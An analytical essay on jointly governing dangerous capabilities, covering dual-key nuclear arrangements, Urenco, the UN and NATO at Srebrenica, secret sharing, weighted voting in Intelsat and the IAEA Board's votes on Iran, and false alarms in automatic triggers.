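The original plan included a stronger barrier, storing the warheads away from the missiles. Fitting them would have taken 24 hours if stored at the main bases and 57 hours if all stored at one depot. British intelligence expected no more than 24 hours' warning of a heavy Soviet attack, so in May 1960 the governments decided to keep the warheads on the missiles. American law required the United States to keep custody of its warheads. One official pointed out that this custody now consisted of holding one of two keys, and that Britain could claim custody on the same grounds.

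The two leaders also needed a quick way to agree. *Report to the President and the Prime Minister* (Murphy and Dean, 1958) set out a procedure in which they would speak to each other personally. It covered Thor, American bombers based in Britain and British bombers carrying nuclear weapons, but not American forces elsewhere. The United States also kept the right to move its bombers from Britain to another country. Britain could therefore prevent a nuclear attack from its own soil but not keep the United States out of a nuclear war.

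In 1963 the United States proposed the NATO Multilateral Force, a jointly owned nuclear-missile fleet that NATO never built. Under the outline attached to *Report from Alessandrini to Saragat concerning the Development of NATO MLF* (Alessandrini, 1963), firing would require either unanimity among the participating countries or the agreement of a named group that included the United States. In *Dictabelt from Mr Smith* (Smith, 1963), an American official suggested a lower voting threshold for decisions about production, deployment and targets. He argued that the American veto would reassure Europeans, because without it there would be moves to push the Americans out of Europe. *The Multilateral Force debates* (Kustnetsov, 2004) reports that the West Germans worried that other European countries could veto the use of the weapons on German territory.

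### A uranium company with three governments

Urenco enriches uranium, raising the share of the isotope that reactors and bombs need. Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands set up the partnership under the Treaty of Almelo, signed in March 1970. The UK Government's *Agreement on Collaboration in the Development and Exploitation of the Gas Centrifuge* (1971) contains the treaty's text. A Joint Committee, with one representative from each government, makes all its decisions unanimously, and its directives bind the companies. The committee must approve exports of equipment and material, transfers of information to other countries, and the sites of major plants.

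If the governments cannot agree on what the treaty's terms mean, an arbitration panel can decide by majority vote. But any of the governments can keep a dispute from the panel by objecting on security grounds. A government could also leave by giving a year's notice once the treaty had been in force for ten years, so none could leave before July 1982. A departing government's promise not to help other countries obtain nuclear weapons would remain in force until the partners had made new arrangements.

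A sale to Brazil tested the unanimity rule. Urenco had contracted to supply fuel for two Brazilian reactors from 1981. Brazil had not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the Dutch wanted strict controls on any plutonium Brazil might later extract from the used fuel. In December 1977 the Dutch government accepted a compromise. Brazil would store the plutonium under International Atomic Energy Agency rules if these existed by 1985, and otherwise under rules that Brazil and the three partners would work out together. The Dutch parliament rejected the compromise a few weeks later and demanded a firmer agreement before Urenco delivered any fuel.

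The CIA's *National Intelligence Daily* (1978) reported in February that the other two partners, Britain and West Germany, thought Dutch obstinacy was damaging Urenco's reputation as a supplier and were willing to supply Brazil without the Dutch. Some West German businessmen were hoping for an excuse to push the Dutch out and build a plant at Gronau, in West Germany. The CIA expected Britain and West Germany to go ahead on their own, even if that destroyed the partnership.

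The British government was satisfied with the existing terms. Hansard (1978), the record of the British Parliament, shows that in March a member asked Tony Benn, the energy minister, whether he would veto the sale. Benn answered that there was "no need for a veto". Hansard also shows that in May another minister told Parliament that the talks with the Dutch, the Germans and Brazil had been long and were continuing.

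The partnership survived. Tractatenblad's *Briefwisseling inzake de levering van verrijkt uranium aan Brazilië* (1978), in the Dutch treaty series, contains the letters in which the Dutch and the Germans settled the matter on 4 September, seven months after the vote in parliament. West Germany promised to obtain Dutch agreement before letting Brazil re-export any uranium that Urenco had enriched in the Netherlands, or any nuclear material made from it. The Dutch thus dropped their objection to the sale in return for a veto over re-export.

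The delay did little harm because deliveries were not due until after an international study of the nuclear fuel cycle had ended, as Benn told Parliament in June, according to Hansard. With years to spare, the three governments could wait for unanimous agreement. The Dutch veto was only a legal right, and the other two governments could have broken the treaty and used the British plant at Capenhurst. But they would have lost the Dutch plant and damaged a partnership they expected to need for decades. Maggi and Morelli described this kind of obedience, in which members accept an unwelcome result for the sake of future cooperation.

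### Two organisations over Bosnia

The UN and NATO had much less time in Bosnia. In June 1993 the Security Council authorised air power in support of UN peacekeepers in and around six towns it had declared "safe areas". NATO supplied the aircraft, and both organisations had to approve an attack. People called this the dual key, but there was no physical lock, so NATO's pilots could have dropped their bombs without the UN's permission.

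The UN's key mattered because Britain, France, the Netherlands and other NATO members had lightly armed soldiers among the peacekeepers, and Bosnian Serb forces could take revenge on them for any bombing. These governments sat on NATO's council, which acts by consensus, so they could insist that the alliance respect the UN's veto. The United States, which had no peacekeepers in Bosnia, was more willing to bomb.

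The arrangement failed an early test in March 1994, when French peacekeepers near Bihać came under fire and asked for help. NATO aircraft were available, but the UN took so long to approve the attack that the pilots lost the chance to make it. The UN became more reluctant to approve air strikes in May 1995, after NATO bombed an ammunition depot near the Bosnian Serb capital and Serb forces took several hundred peacekeepers hostage.

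On 6 July 1995 Bosnian Serb forces attacked Srebrenica, a safe area guarded by a Dutch battalion. The Dutch commander, Thom Karremans, could ask for close air support, meaning air attacks on forces threatening his troops. His request had to pass through UN offices in Tuzla and Sarajevo to the headquarters in Zagreb. There it needed the approval of the force commander, General Bernard Janvier, and of Yasushi Akashi, the Secretary-General's civilian representative. NATO then had to agree.

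The requests went as follows:

- **6 and 8 July.** Karremans's appeals got no further than Sarajevo, where officers thought the situation did not meet the UN's conditions for using air power.
- **10 July.** The UN had ordered the Dutch to block the road into the town and had warned the Serbs not to attack them. In the evening Serb infantry advanced, and a request reached Janvier. He discussed it with his staff until the advance had paused and darkness had fallen, and then put off a decision.
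- **11 July.** The Dutch in Srebrenica expected aircraft to attack early in the morning, while their superiors were waiting for a new request. Aircraft that had been circling since about six o'clock had to go back to Italy to refuel. Akashi gave his approval shortly after noon, and the first bombs fell at about 2.40 p.m., when Serb soldiers were already in the town.

The Serbs threatened to kill captured Dutch soldiers and shell the refugees, and the Dutch defence minister asked Akashi to call off further attacks. Over the following days Serb forces murdered more than 7,000 men and boys.

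Nobody can be sure that earlier bombing would have saved the town. The UN's delays also had causes besides the number of keys, including the misunderstanding on the last morning and Janvier's fear for his soldiers. But although there were only two keys, a request had to pass through Tuzla, Sarajevo, Janvier, Akashi and NATO, and could fail at any of the five. If each independently let through four out of five justified requests, only 33% would pass all five, the same as under unanimity among the five owners. NATO was ready to act throughout, so every refusal and delay came from inside the UN.

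The governments changed the rule within weeks. They met in London on 21 July and threatened a large air campaign if the Serbs attacked Goražde, another safe area. NATO soon extended the threat to cover attacks on the remaining safe areas. On 26 July the Secretary-General, Boutros Boutros-Ghali, transferred the UN's key for air strikes from the civilian side to Janvier. A request now needed approval from one military commander in each organisation.

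On 28 August a mortar shell killed about forty people at a market in Sarajevo. Janvier was away, so the British general Rupert Smith held the UN's key. He waited for the last peacekeepers to leave Goražde, where the Serbs could have taken them hostage, then agreed to the strikes. NATO began bombing on 30 August and continued, with a pause, until mid-September, when the Serbs agreed to pull their heavy weapons back from Sarajevo.

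Both keys were required before and after the change. The difference was that fewer people controlled the UN's key, the governments had agreed on the response in advance, and the Serbs had fewer people within reach to take hostage. Having fewer people control the key also meant that fewer officials could have caught a mistake before the bombing, such as if the Serbs had not fired the shell, as they maintained.

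### Splitting a key among many owners

Mechanical locks suit two owners but become clumsy with more. Adi Shamir's 1979 paper *How to Share a Secret* opens with a puzzle about eleven scientists who want a cabinet that any six of them, but no fewer, can open. Each of the 462 possible groups of five needs a padlock that none of its members can open, so each scientist would have to carry 252 keys.

Shamir's solution gives each owner a different piece of information about a single secret number, such as the password to a digital lock. Suppose the secret is 7 and any two of three owners should be able to recover it.

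1. Choose a prime number larger than the secret, say 11, and count as if on a clock with the hours 0 to 10. On this clock 12 is the same as 1, and −4 is the same as 7.
2. Pick a random number from 0 to 10, say 5. Draw a line that starts at a height of 7 and rises by 5 at each step.
3. Tell each owner the height of the line at a different step. After one step it is 12, which the clock turns into 1. After two steps it is 17, or 6, and after three steps it is 22, or 0.
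4. Destroy the original secret and the random number.

The three shares are 1, 6 and 0. When the first two owners meet, they find that the line rises by 5 between their shares. They go back one step from the first share and get 1 − 5 = −4, which is 7 on the clock. The second and third owners can do the same. The fall from 6 to 0 equals a rise of 5 on the clock, so they go back two steps from 6 and get 6 − 10 = −4, or 7.

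The second owner alone knows only that the line has a height of 6 after two steps. If the secret were 0, the line would have to rise by 3 at each step, and if it were 1, by 8. Each of the eleven possible secrets fits exactly one rise, and all the rises were equally likely, so this owner knows no more about the secret than a stranger does. Without the clock, using ordinary whole numbers and a rising line, the second owner could tell that the secret was even and no larger than 6.

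The scheme can require three owners if the line is replaced with a curve that three points determine. For the five owners of the earlier examples, the height after x steps could be 7 + 5x + 3x², where 5 and 3 are random. On the same clock, the shares are 4, 7, 5, 9 and 8. The first three owners can recover the secret by calculating 3 × 4 − 3 × 7 + 5, which is −4, or 7 on the clock. Any other three can do it with different multipliers. Two owners cannot, because every possible secret fits exactly one curve through both of their points. In general, k owners can recover the secret if the curve has k − 1 random numbers, and any smaller group learns nothing about it.

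Real systems use numbers with dozens of digits, so that nobody can find the secret by trying every possibility. The quota then holds without police or a treaty to enforce it. If four of five owners must take part, three governments cannot open the lock even with the world's best computers. With a quota of three out of five, the owners can lose two shares and still open the lock, but losing a third would shut them out for ever.

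### What a split key cannot prevent

Any three of the five shares open the lock, regardless of who controls them. A government that secretly owns or threatens three of the holders can therefore open it alone. The owners then face a hostile bloc of three without knowing it exists. Giving shares to different companies or agencies helps little if they all obey the same government or keep their shares on computers with the same security flaw.

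An owner can also lie about their share when the owners combine them. Suppose the third owner in the last example reports 6 instead of 5. The group calculates 3 × 4 − 3 × 7 + 6 = −3, or 8, and the lock stays shut. The liar knows this is one too high and can come back later with the right number. Cryptographers have designed ways to check shares before anyone combines them, and to create a key in pieces so that no single person ever knows all of it.

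Once three owners have jointly recovered a secret, each of them knows it and can use it again without the others. Newer methods avoid this by letting owners approve an order jointly without assembling the key, so each order needs a new quorum. These methods work well for a missile that checks the approval before it fires, but badly for information, such as the design of a bomb or the weights of an AI model, because whoever unlocks it once can keep an unlocked copy.

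For the same reason, a split key controls the start of an operation better than its end. Five owners can make three shares necessary to launch a missile, but withdrawing the shares afterwards will not bring it back. If the owners want to be able to stop an operation, they must design it to need repeated approval. Any group large enough to block a quorum can then shut it down, even when stopping would do the most harm.

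### Possession

All these arrangements are weaker against an owner who physically holds the capability. The country where a missile stands can surround the base, remove the foreign officer and give its engineers time to replace the lock. A good lock may delay them for weeks or months, which gives the other owners time to respond, but someone who can take a weapon apart will probably defeat the lock eventually. Possession also mattered in the outline for the Multilateral Force, which gave each country an absolute right to take back any missiles and warheads it had supplied if the force broke up. The warheads would therefore have returned to the United States however the owners had voted.

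In 1946 the American planners hoped to make possession a safeguard by giving every important country a share of the plants. Baruch kept this idea and also wanted to disperse the stocks of uranium and bomb material, so that a state that seized everything on its soil would gain only part of the total.

Spreading the plants among several countries makes a seizure more likely but usually reduces how much material is taken. Suppose, for illustration, that any host has a 2% chance of seizing its plant in a given year. If one country hosts everything, a seizure takes the whole stock. If ten countries host a tenth each and decide independently, the chance that at least one seizes its plant rises to 18%, but it would usually get only a tenth of the material. The average loss is the same, so spreading the plants is an improvement only if a tenth of the material is much less than a tenth as dangerous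 as all of it. That may be true if a tenth makes one bomb, since Baruch thought no nation would start a war with only one, but it is false if a tenth is enough to destroy several cities.

Each host's decision would also depend on what the others did. After the first seizure, each of the other nine would have a reason to seize its own plant before its neighbours seized theirs. The planners saw this as a deterrent, and it might have worked, but if it failed once, a single breach could have started an arms race among ten countries with a year's head start.

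Owners can also divide a capability into different parts instead of similar ones. Thor did this to some extent, since British crews operated the missiles while Americans kept custody of the warheads. In a nuclear industry, one country might enrich the uranium, a second make the fuel and a third run the reactors. If none of them could do the others' work, a host that seized its own plant would have only one stage of the process. However, every host would also get a veto over the whole system, because the other plants would soon stand idle if any one of them closed.

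## Majority and weighted voting, and control by a bloc

The obvious alternative to giving every owner a veto is to let a majority decide, so that no single owner can stop the rest. But a group that reliably holds more than half the votes can run the capability as if it were its own. In 1946, the Soviet Union feared that countries friendly to the United States would do this.

### How a bloc gains control

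The group that controls a majority vote can be much smaller than a majority. Suppose 13 of 25 owners always vote together and settle their position beforehand by a majority among themselves. Seven of the 13 can then decide for all 25. If those seven first settle their own position in the same way, four are enough.

A bloc just short of a majority can gain one by admitting friendly states. With 5 votes of 11, it cannot pass anything alone. But if one outsider helps it admit two such states, it will hold 7 votes of 13 and no longer need the outsider's vote.

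Control of the agenda can matter as much as votes. Suppose three owners of a missile shield must choose between a new radar in the north, one in the south, or no radar. Their preferences, from best to worst, are:

- **Owner 1:** north, south, none
- **Owner 2:** south, none, north
- **Owner 3:** none, north, south

Two of the three prefer north to south, two prefer south to none, and two prefer none to north. If the chair holds a vote between two options and then between the winner and the third, the third always wins, so the chair can get any result by choosing the order. The others could prevent this by voting against their real preferences in the first round, but only if they knew the order and one another's preferences.

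### Votes and voting power

When owners have unequal votes, an owner's share of the votes is a poor guide to its influence. The Banzhaf index, named after the American lawyer John Banzhaf, measures how often an owner's vote is decisive. It is the fraction of all possible combinations of the other owners' votes in which the proposal passes if this owner votes yes and fails if it votes no. If all combinations are equally likely, this fraction is the probability that the owner's vote changes the outcome.

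Suppose four owners hold 51, 25, 14 and 10 votes, in proportion to the money they put in. For each owner, the other three can vote in eight ways, and the owner is decisive when its own vote determines the result. Under a simple majority, the owner with 51 votes is decisive in all eight cases and the others in none, so the other three have paid for 49% of the capability but have no say in its use. If the largest owner gave one vote each to the next two, leaving 49, 26, 15 and 10, it would be decisive in six of the eight cases and each of the others in two.

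A higher quota also gives the smaller owners some influence. The table uses the original votes again. The last column gives the share of proposals that pass if every owner votes yes half the time.

| Votes needed | Owner with 51 | Owner with 25 | Owner with 14 | Owner with 10 | Proposals passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| 60 | 87.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% | 44% |
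| 67 | 62.5% | 37.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% | 31% |
| 80 | 37.5% | 37.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% | 19% |
| 100 | 12.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% | 6% |

When a decision needs 60 votes, the owner with 25 has no more power than the owner with 10, because the largest owner, with 51, needs the support of only one other owner, and it can be any of them. Raising the threshold to 80 makes the owner with 25 as powerful as the owner with 51, because nothing can pass unless both agree.

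The index unrealistically treats votes as independent coin tosses. If the three smaller owners always vote together, a quota of 60 gives their bloc and the largest owner equal power.

### The American majority in Intelsat

In August 1964 the United States and its allies founded Intelsat, a consortium that owned and ran satellites for international telephone calls and television. Its founding treaty, the *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (UK Treaty Series, 1966), gave each member votes equal to its percentage share of the costs. The United States had 61 votes, Britain had 8.4, France and West Germany had 6.1 each, and no other member had more than 3.75.

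The members based these shares on expected telephone traffic. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), they also counted domestic calls over more than two thousand kilometres. Calls to Hawaii, Guam and Puerto Rico therefore increased the American share.

The treaty required Intelsat's governing committee to seek unanimity. If that failed, a majority of the votes cast was enough for ordinary matters, so the United States, with 61 of the 100 votes, could decide them alone. A stricter rule covered fourteen listed matters, including the type of satellite, the budget, large contracts, launches and the financial terms for new members. On these, the votes in favour had to exceed the largest member's vote by at least 12.5, so the threshold was 73.5. The United States could therefore veto these decisions but needed other members' votes to pass them.

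The margin fell to 8.5 votes if the committee had not decided within sixty days on the type of satellite for the global system, or on a particular budget item, contract or launch. Canada, Australia and Japan together held exactly 8.5 votes, so with their support the United States could then pass these decisions even if every European member objected. Forethought reports that the Americans had insisted on including these three countries in the negotiations as a counterweight to Europe.

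The European governments had negotiated as a bloc. If they also voted as one, with 30.5 votes, the Banzhaf index gives the following results:

| Type of decision | United States | Europe | Canada, Australia and Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary matters | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Listed matters | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Some listed matters after sixty days | 56% | 44% | 6% each |

For the first sixty days, a united Europe had as much power as the United States over the listed matters. Canada, Australia and Japan had no influence until that deadline passed, so they had a reason to let the committee miss it.

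The treaty also gave the United States much of the control over the agenda. Comsat, the American company that held the American votes, managed the system. It drew up budgets, recommended the type of satellite and evaluated bids. The committee had to approve contracts above $500,000, but Comsat chose which bid to recommend. It had ordered the first satellite before the other members signed, and the treaty required them to honour such contracts.

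New members reduced everyone's share, but the treaty capped their combined votes at 17%, which would have left the United States with 50.6%. Europe had more to lose, because once newcomers held about 4.4% of the votes, they could have joined Canada, Australia and Japan to supply the required 12.5, and a united Europe could no longer have blocked anything. The financial terms for new members were among the fourteen listed matters, so Europe had some control over how soon it lost that power.

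Forethought notes that the committee made most decisions unanimously and that Intelsat achieved global coverage in 1969. Unanimity may mean that the allies were satisfied, or that they saw no point in voting against a member with 61 votes. The European governments had considered threatening to build a rival system but lacked the technology.

They also knew that the arrangement was temporary, because the United States had promised to renegotiate it in return for control at the start. The new agreements, which took effect in 1973, capped American votes at 40%, regardless of how much the country used the system, and transferred management from Comsat to Intelsat itself by 1979. An owner may accept a dominant partner more readily if the treaty sets a time for renegotiating that dominance. But an American majority could at worst overcharge France or give its contracts to someone else, while a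 majority in control of a missile force could do far more harm before any renegotiation began.

### The IAEA's Board and Iran

The Board of Governors of the International Atomic Energy Agency gives each of its 35 members one vote. Under the agency's statute, a majority of those present and voting decides most questions, including whether a state has broken its obligations, but the budget requires a two-thirds majority.

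When votes are equal, much depends on who gets a seat. On the International Atomic Energy Agency's Board, 13 seats go to states with advanced nuclear technology, and the agency's General Conference elects the other 22 members for two years (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024, *Governing dual-use technologies*). The outgoing Board chooses those 13 states.

Mayhew (2026), in *A Long and Tiresome Journey*, traces seventy years of argument over this system. When twelve countries drafted the statute in 1956, the Indian delegate warned that a few industrial powers would dominate the Board and create "a colonial situation as bad or worse" than any before it. Belgium, which then produced much of the raw material, replied that there would be no agency without the producers and that they should have seats by right. Members have enlarged the Board twice, in 1963 and 1973. In 1999 they agreed to enlarge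 it again, but that change has still not entered into force.

The vote against Iran on 12 June 2025 shows how such a majority forms. The United States, Britain, France and Germany proposed the resolution, and only Russia, China and Burkina Faso voted against it, according to the Kyabram Free Press' *Big step as Iran found in breach of nuclear obligations*. Four votes in favour would have been enough to pass it, because abstentions do not count.

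The resolution's preamble (IAEA, 2025) lists five earlier resolutions since 2020 that called on Iran to cooperate. It also accuses Iran of "sanitizing locations".

Iran called the IAEA Board's critical resolution "political" and announced a new enrichment plant "in a secure location" the same day (Michigan Public's *Iran says it will create a new uranium enrichment facility*, 2025). When the Board passed another in November, Iran cancelled an agreement on resuming inspections at the sites that Israel and the United States had bombed in June (Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*).

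The table also includes the votes of June 2024, from The Iran Primer's *IAEA Board of Governors Censures Iran*, and June 2026, from ExchangeMonitor's *IAEA Board of Governors passes resolution ordering Iran disclosure* (2026).

| Vote on Iran | For | Against | Abstained | States against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | 20 | 2 | 12 | Russia, China |
| June 2025 | 19 | 3 | 11 | Russia, China, Burkina Faso |
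| November 2025 | 19 | 3 | 12 | Russia, China, Niger |
| June 2026 | 21 | 3 | 10 | Russia, China, Niger |
| September 2026 | 23 | 3 | 8 | Russia, China, Niger |

After the board voted in September to refer Iran to the Security Council, Iran's ambassador, Reza Najafi, called the resolution a "political tool" that had ruined confidence in the agency's impartiality. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.N. nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the U.N. Security Council* (2026) also quotes an Iranian deputy foreign minister, who complained that the states behind the resolution had attacked Iran's facilities, disrupted inspections and then used the disruption "as a pretext".

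The stable totals are weak evidence of capture, although they resemble bloc voting. The majority survived even though many of the elected members changed between 2024 and 2026. If the four sponsors had abstained as interested parties, the resolution of June 2025 would still have passed by 15 votes to 3, and the referral by 19 to 3. The totals cannot show whether the sponsors put pressure on other governments, or why about a third of the Board abstained in most of these votes.

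The complaint about pretexts is stronger against the later resolutions. The June 2025 finding concerned Iran's conduct from 2019 onwards, before the bombing. By September 2026 the United States was at war with Iran and sponsoring a resolution about Iran's failure to open sites that American aircraft had bombed. The statute's voting rules for the Board do not require a member to abstain when it is at war with the accused state.

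The danger is smaller because the Board cannot impose UN sanctions. After it reported Iran to the Security Council in 2006, the Council imposed them with Russia and China's agreement. In 2026 both countries opposed the referral, so the Board's majority had little prospect of getting the Council to punish Iran.

### Why outvoted members stay

An organisation may break down even if one bloc wins every vote, because in Maggi and Morelli's model outvoted members comply with majority decisions only if they expect enough benefit from future cooperation.

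In an example with five owners, a joint action brings each owner a benefit of 1, but only if all five take part. Taking part imposes a burden of 0.5 on a willing owner and 1.4 on a reluctant one, so a willing owner gains 0.5 overall and a reluctant one loses 0.4. If three owners are willing, the group gains 3 × 0.5 − 2 × 0.4 = 0.7. If only two are willing, it loses 0.2. The best quota is therefore three votes in favour.

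If each owner is equally likely to be willing or reluctant on any future issue, membership is worth an average of 0.109 per decision. An outvoted owner can save 0.4 by refusing to take part, but cooperation then ends. It will obey only if future cooperation is worth at least 0.4 to it, or about 3.7 times the average value per decision. In Maggi and Morelli's formula, future cooperation is worth δ/(1 − δ) times that average, where δ is the weight an owner gives to each decision relative to the one before, so δ must be at least 0.79.

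A quota of four makes obedience harder. An outvoted owner still saves 0.4 by refusing, but membership is now worth only 0.066 per decision because the owners pass up some useful actions. For an outvoted owner to obey, the future must be worth 6.1 average decisions, so δ must be at least 0.86. Unanimity removes the problem because nobody is outvoted, but it reduces the value of membership to 0.016.

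Majority rule should therefore last longest among stable governments that often decide things together. Maggi and Morelli also find that majority rule is easier to sustain when members tend to want the same things, because membership is then worth more. They add that the majority can compensate the losers, but members may pretend to object to be paid, and the majority may refuse to pay.

An owner facing a permanent hostile bloc does not have the equal chances that the model assumes. If that owner is always the reluctant one, it loses 0.4 whenever an action passes and gains nothing at other times, so it should leave no matter how patient it is. A bloc that wants to keep the other owners must let them win sometimes or pay them.

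Iran's conduct after the votes partly fits this account. It has not left the inspection system, but it wants something in return for full compliance. The Arms Control Association reports that in September 2026 Iran's president said the country would accept verification as part of a diplomatic agreement. The continuing war gives Iran other reasons to refuse inspectors, so the votes explain only part of its behaviour.

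### Remedies against capture

The most common protection is a supermajority, which works if the bloc is smaller than the quota. In all five votes on Iran, at least 86% of the votes cast were in favour, so even a quota of three quarters of the votes cast would not have changed any result. But a quota of two thirds of all seats would have defeated all five resolutions.

The IAEA statute lets a simple majority of the Board decide which additional questions require a two-thirds majority. A bloc with a simple majority could therefore refuse to add such a requirement, and could presumably remove one that an earlier Board had added.

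A double majority requires a proposal to pass two different counts. In the European Union's Council, for example, most laws need the support of 55% of member states representing 65% of the population. Suppose the four owners with 51, 25, 14 and 10 votes required both a majority of votes and the agreement of three of the four owners. The largest owner would then be decisive 50% of the time and each of the others 25%, while a quarter of proposals would pass. The two smallest owners would have twice the power they have under any of the higher quotas in the earlier table.

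Under a double majority, an owner can gain influence by bringing in friendly new members, because each one counts as a full owner however little it contributes. If the largest owner brought in two client states with one vote each, and the rule became four owners out of six, it would need only one of the other three original owners to reach four. Owners who adopt a double majority should therefore set a stricter rule for admitting members than for ordinary decisions.

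Owners can also exempt some decisions from majority rule. Intelsat's treaty estimated the cost of the system at $200 million and obliged each member to pay no more than its share of that. The members had to hold a special conference before the total could exceed $300 million. No amendment to the agreement on finances could impose a new financial obligation on a member without its consent. These limits worked like a veto that each member could use only to protect its own money. The owners of a missile shield could similarly forbid its use against a member's territory without that member's consent, but such a clause would also protect a member that attacked the others.

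Limits of this kind need someone to interpret them, and a captured majority will interpret them in its own favour. Intelsat's members agreed to let an impartial tribunal settle legal disputes. According to the UK Treaty Series, the arbitration agreement opened for signature in June 1965 but had not entered into force when the British government sent the text to press, well over a year after Intelsat began work.

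Judicial review suits disputes about money, because a court can order repayment years later. It is much less useful against a missile strike, unless the owners must wait for a ruling before they fire, which gives the judges a veto. Governments have also been reluctant to let courts review judgments about weapons. The standard IAEA inspection agreement sends most disputes to arbitration, but not disputes over a finding by the IAEA's Board that it cannot rule out the diversion of nuclear material. A tribunal could still review slower decisions, such as whether a bloc had expelled a member lawfully.

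### Capture by a single owner

Defenders of majority rule can reply that a veto also allows capture, because one member can force inaction. The Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinates controls on exports of arms and related technology, decides by consensus. Wasil and colleagues report accusations that Russia alone has blocked updates to the group's control lists. The old lists remain in force, but they cover less of what matters as new technologies appear. A member that wants weak controls can therefore get them by refusing updates. The damage is limited because the other members can still tighten their own export laws, but owners that hand their only defences to a joint body lose the option of acting alone.

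A veto is also much easier to capture than a majority. Suppose each of ten owners has a 5% chance of turning hostile, independently of the others. Under unanimity, the chance that at least one of them turns hostile and can block everything is 40%. The chance that at least six turn hostile and control a simple majority is about three in a million.

Alliances make this comparison less one-sided. If six of the ten owners are close allies who would turn hostile together, and the chance of that is also 5%, then the chance of a hostile majority is 5%, while the chance of a hostile veto under unanimity is still about 23%. On these numbers, majority rule is safer unless a captured majority does more than about four and a half times the harm of a captured veto. The harm would easily exceed that if the bloc could fire the joint missiles at the other owners, but probably not if it could only send inspectors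 to their reactors.

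## Automatic triggers and false alarms

Blocs and vetoes cause harm when owners vote during a crisis. An automatic trigger avoids that vote, but the owners then depend on instruments, and on the people who read them, to detect the event that sets it off.

### The parts of a trigger

Suppose the owners of the 1946 atomic plants agree that any seizure will lead to a blockade. Their rule needs six parts. The table compares it with the circuit breaker that China's stock exchanges used in January 2016 to halt trading when prices moved sharply.

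| Part | Seized atomic plant | China's circuit breaker |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement | Number of armed soldiers inside the fence | Movement of a share index during the day |
| Threshold | Ten soldiers for one hour | 5%, then 7% |
| Certifier | The Authority's director | Nobody beyond the published index |
| Delay | 48 hours | None |
| Abort | The director withdraws the certificate | None |
| Action | A naval blockade of the host | A halt of 15 minutes at 5%, and for the rest of the day at 7% |

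A 48-hour delay gives the director time to discover that the soldiers came to put out a fire, but it also gives a guilty host time to drive the plutonium away. The power to abort can rest with one official or with the owners as a group, who might stop the action by a vote, as under snapback.

The main attraction of a trigger is speed. The five owners in the earlier example needed 68.5 days on average to reach unanimity. A Soviet land-based missile needed about 30 minutes to reach the United States, and one from a submarine could take less, according to *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* by US senators Hart and Goldwater (1980). A trigger saves the most time when the owners already control whatever carries out the action. A joint missile force could fire within seconds of a certificate, but governments would still have to send ships for a blockade.

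A trigger can also make a threat more believable. Suppose a host would gain 10 from seizing the plant and lose 30 from a blockade. It will seize the plant unless it thinks the chance of a blockade is above one in three. If the other owners would lose trade by blockading it, or if one of its friends holds a veto, it may put the chance at one in ten and go ahead. If it thought an automatic trigger would work nine times in ten, it would expect to lose more than it gained.

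Finally, a hostile or bribed owner can't block an automatic trigger by withholding a vote. If four of the five owners had to approve a blockade, the host could prevent it by bribing two of them. With the trigger, the host would have to corrupt the director or tamper with the cameras, which may be harder or easier than bribing two owners, depending on how many people have to certify the seizure.

### How often an alarm is genuine

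Suppose a real attack comes once a century on average, sensors detect 99% of attacks, and false alarms come once a decade. Over a thousand years, the owners could expect 9.9 genuine alarms and 100 false ones, so 9% of alarms would be genuine. If the owners responded automatically to every alarm, they would have a 95% chance of launching at least one wrongful attack within thirty years.

Detecting more attacks would hardly make the alarms more reliable. Sensors that never missed an attack would raise the share of alarms that are genuine from 9.0% to 9.1%, whereas cutting false alarms to one a century would raise it to 50%.

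When the odds are ten to one that an alarm is false, acting on every alarm makes sense only if a missed attack does more than ten times the harm of a mistaken response. That is easy to believe if the response is to send bomber crews to their aircraft, but very hard to believe if it is to launch the bombs.

The owners can do better by waiting or by asking for a second judgment. If false alarms last three minutes on average and are equally likely to clear up at any moment, 3.6% of them last more than ten minutes. Alternatively, the five owners from the earlier example could study each alarm and vote, with a quota of four.

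| Rule | Wrongful actions per century | Real attacks answered | Share of actions that are justified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act on every alarm | 10 | 99% | 9% |
| Act if the alarm lasts ten minutes | 0.36 | 99% | 74% |
| Act if four of five owners agree | 0.07 | 73% | 92% |

The vote prevents about 0.29 more wrongful actions a century than waiting does, but leaves about 0.26 more real attacks unanswered, so the choice is close if both errors do equal harm. Waiting works only if the owners can spare the ten minutes and false alarms clear up by themselves. The vote would take longer than waiting, and five governments could hardly study the evidence while missiles were in the air.

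### Combining sensors

Engineers usually try to reduce false alarms by requiring several sensors to agree. If two out of three must agree, one broken sensor cannot trigger the action alone or block it when the other two detect an attack. Suppose each sensor gives a false signal on 1% of days, so one sensor alone would cause a false alarm about every hundred days. If the sensors err independently, the two-out-of-three rule cuts the daily chance to 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or about 0.03%, which is one false alarm in about nine years. If each sensor also misses 1% of attacks, the three together miss about 0.03%.

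The gain shrinks quickly if the sensors share a weakness. Suppose one in ten of each sensor's false signals has a cause that affects all three, such as a solar storm. Shared causes then produce a false alarm on 0.1% of days, and independent errors add another 0.02%, so a false alarm occurs about every two years. Adding more sensors of the same kind cannot bring the rate below 0.1% of days.

A shared computer can eliminate the gain from using three sensors. If all three report through one machine that itself generates a false attack warning on 1% of days, the total false alarm rate is 1.03%, slightly worse than a single sensor with no computer.

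The designers of the American warning system tried to avoid shared weaknesses by using two types of sensor that relied on different physics. Satellites detected the heat of a missile's engine, and ground radars then detected the missile itself. Sunlight on a cloud might fool a satellite, but it would not show up on radar.

### The American false warnings of 1979 and 1980

American warning officers discussed doubtful signals in three kinds of conference. For the eighteen months to June 1980, Hart and Goldwater counted 3,703 routine conferences and 147 about signals that might have meant a threat to North America. Four went to the next level, which brought in senior commanders. The officers never called the third kind, a missile attack conference, which would have included the President.

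None of these signals came from an attack. If an automatic trigger had responded whenever senior commanders joined in, and real attacks came once a century, about one response in 270 would have been justified.

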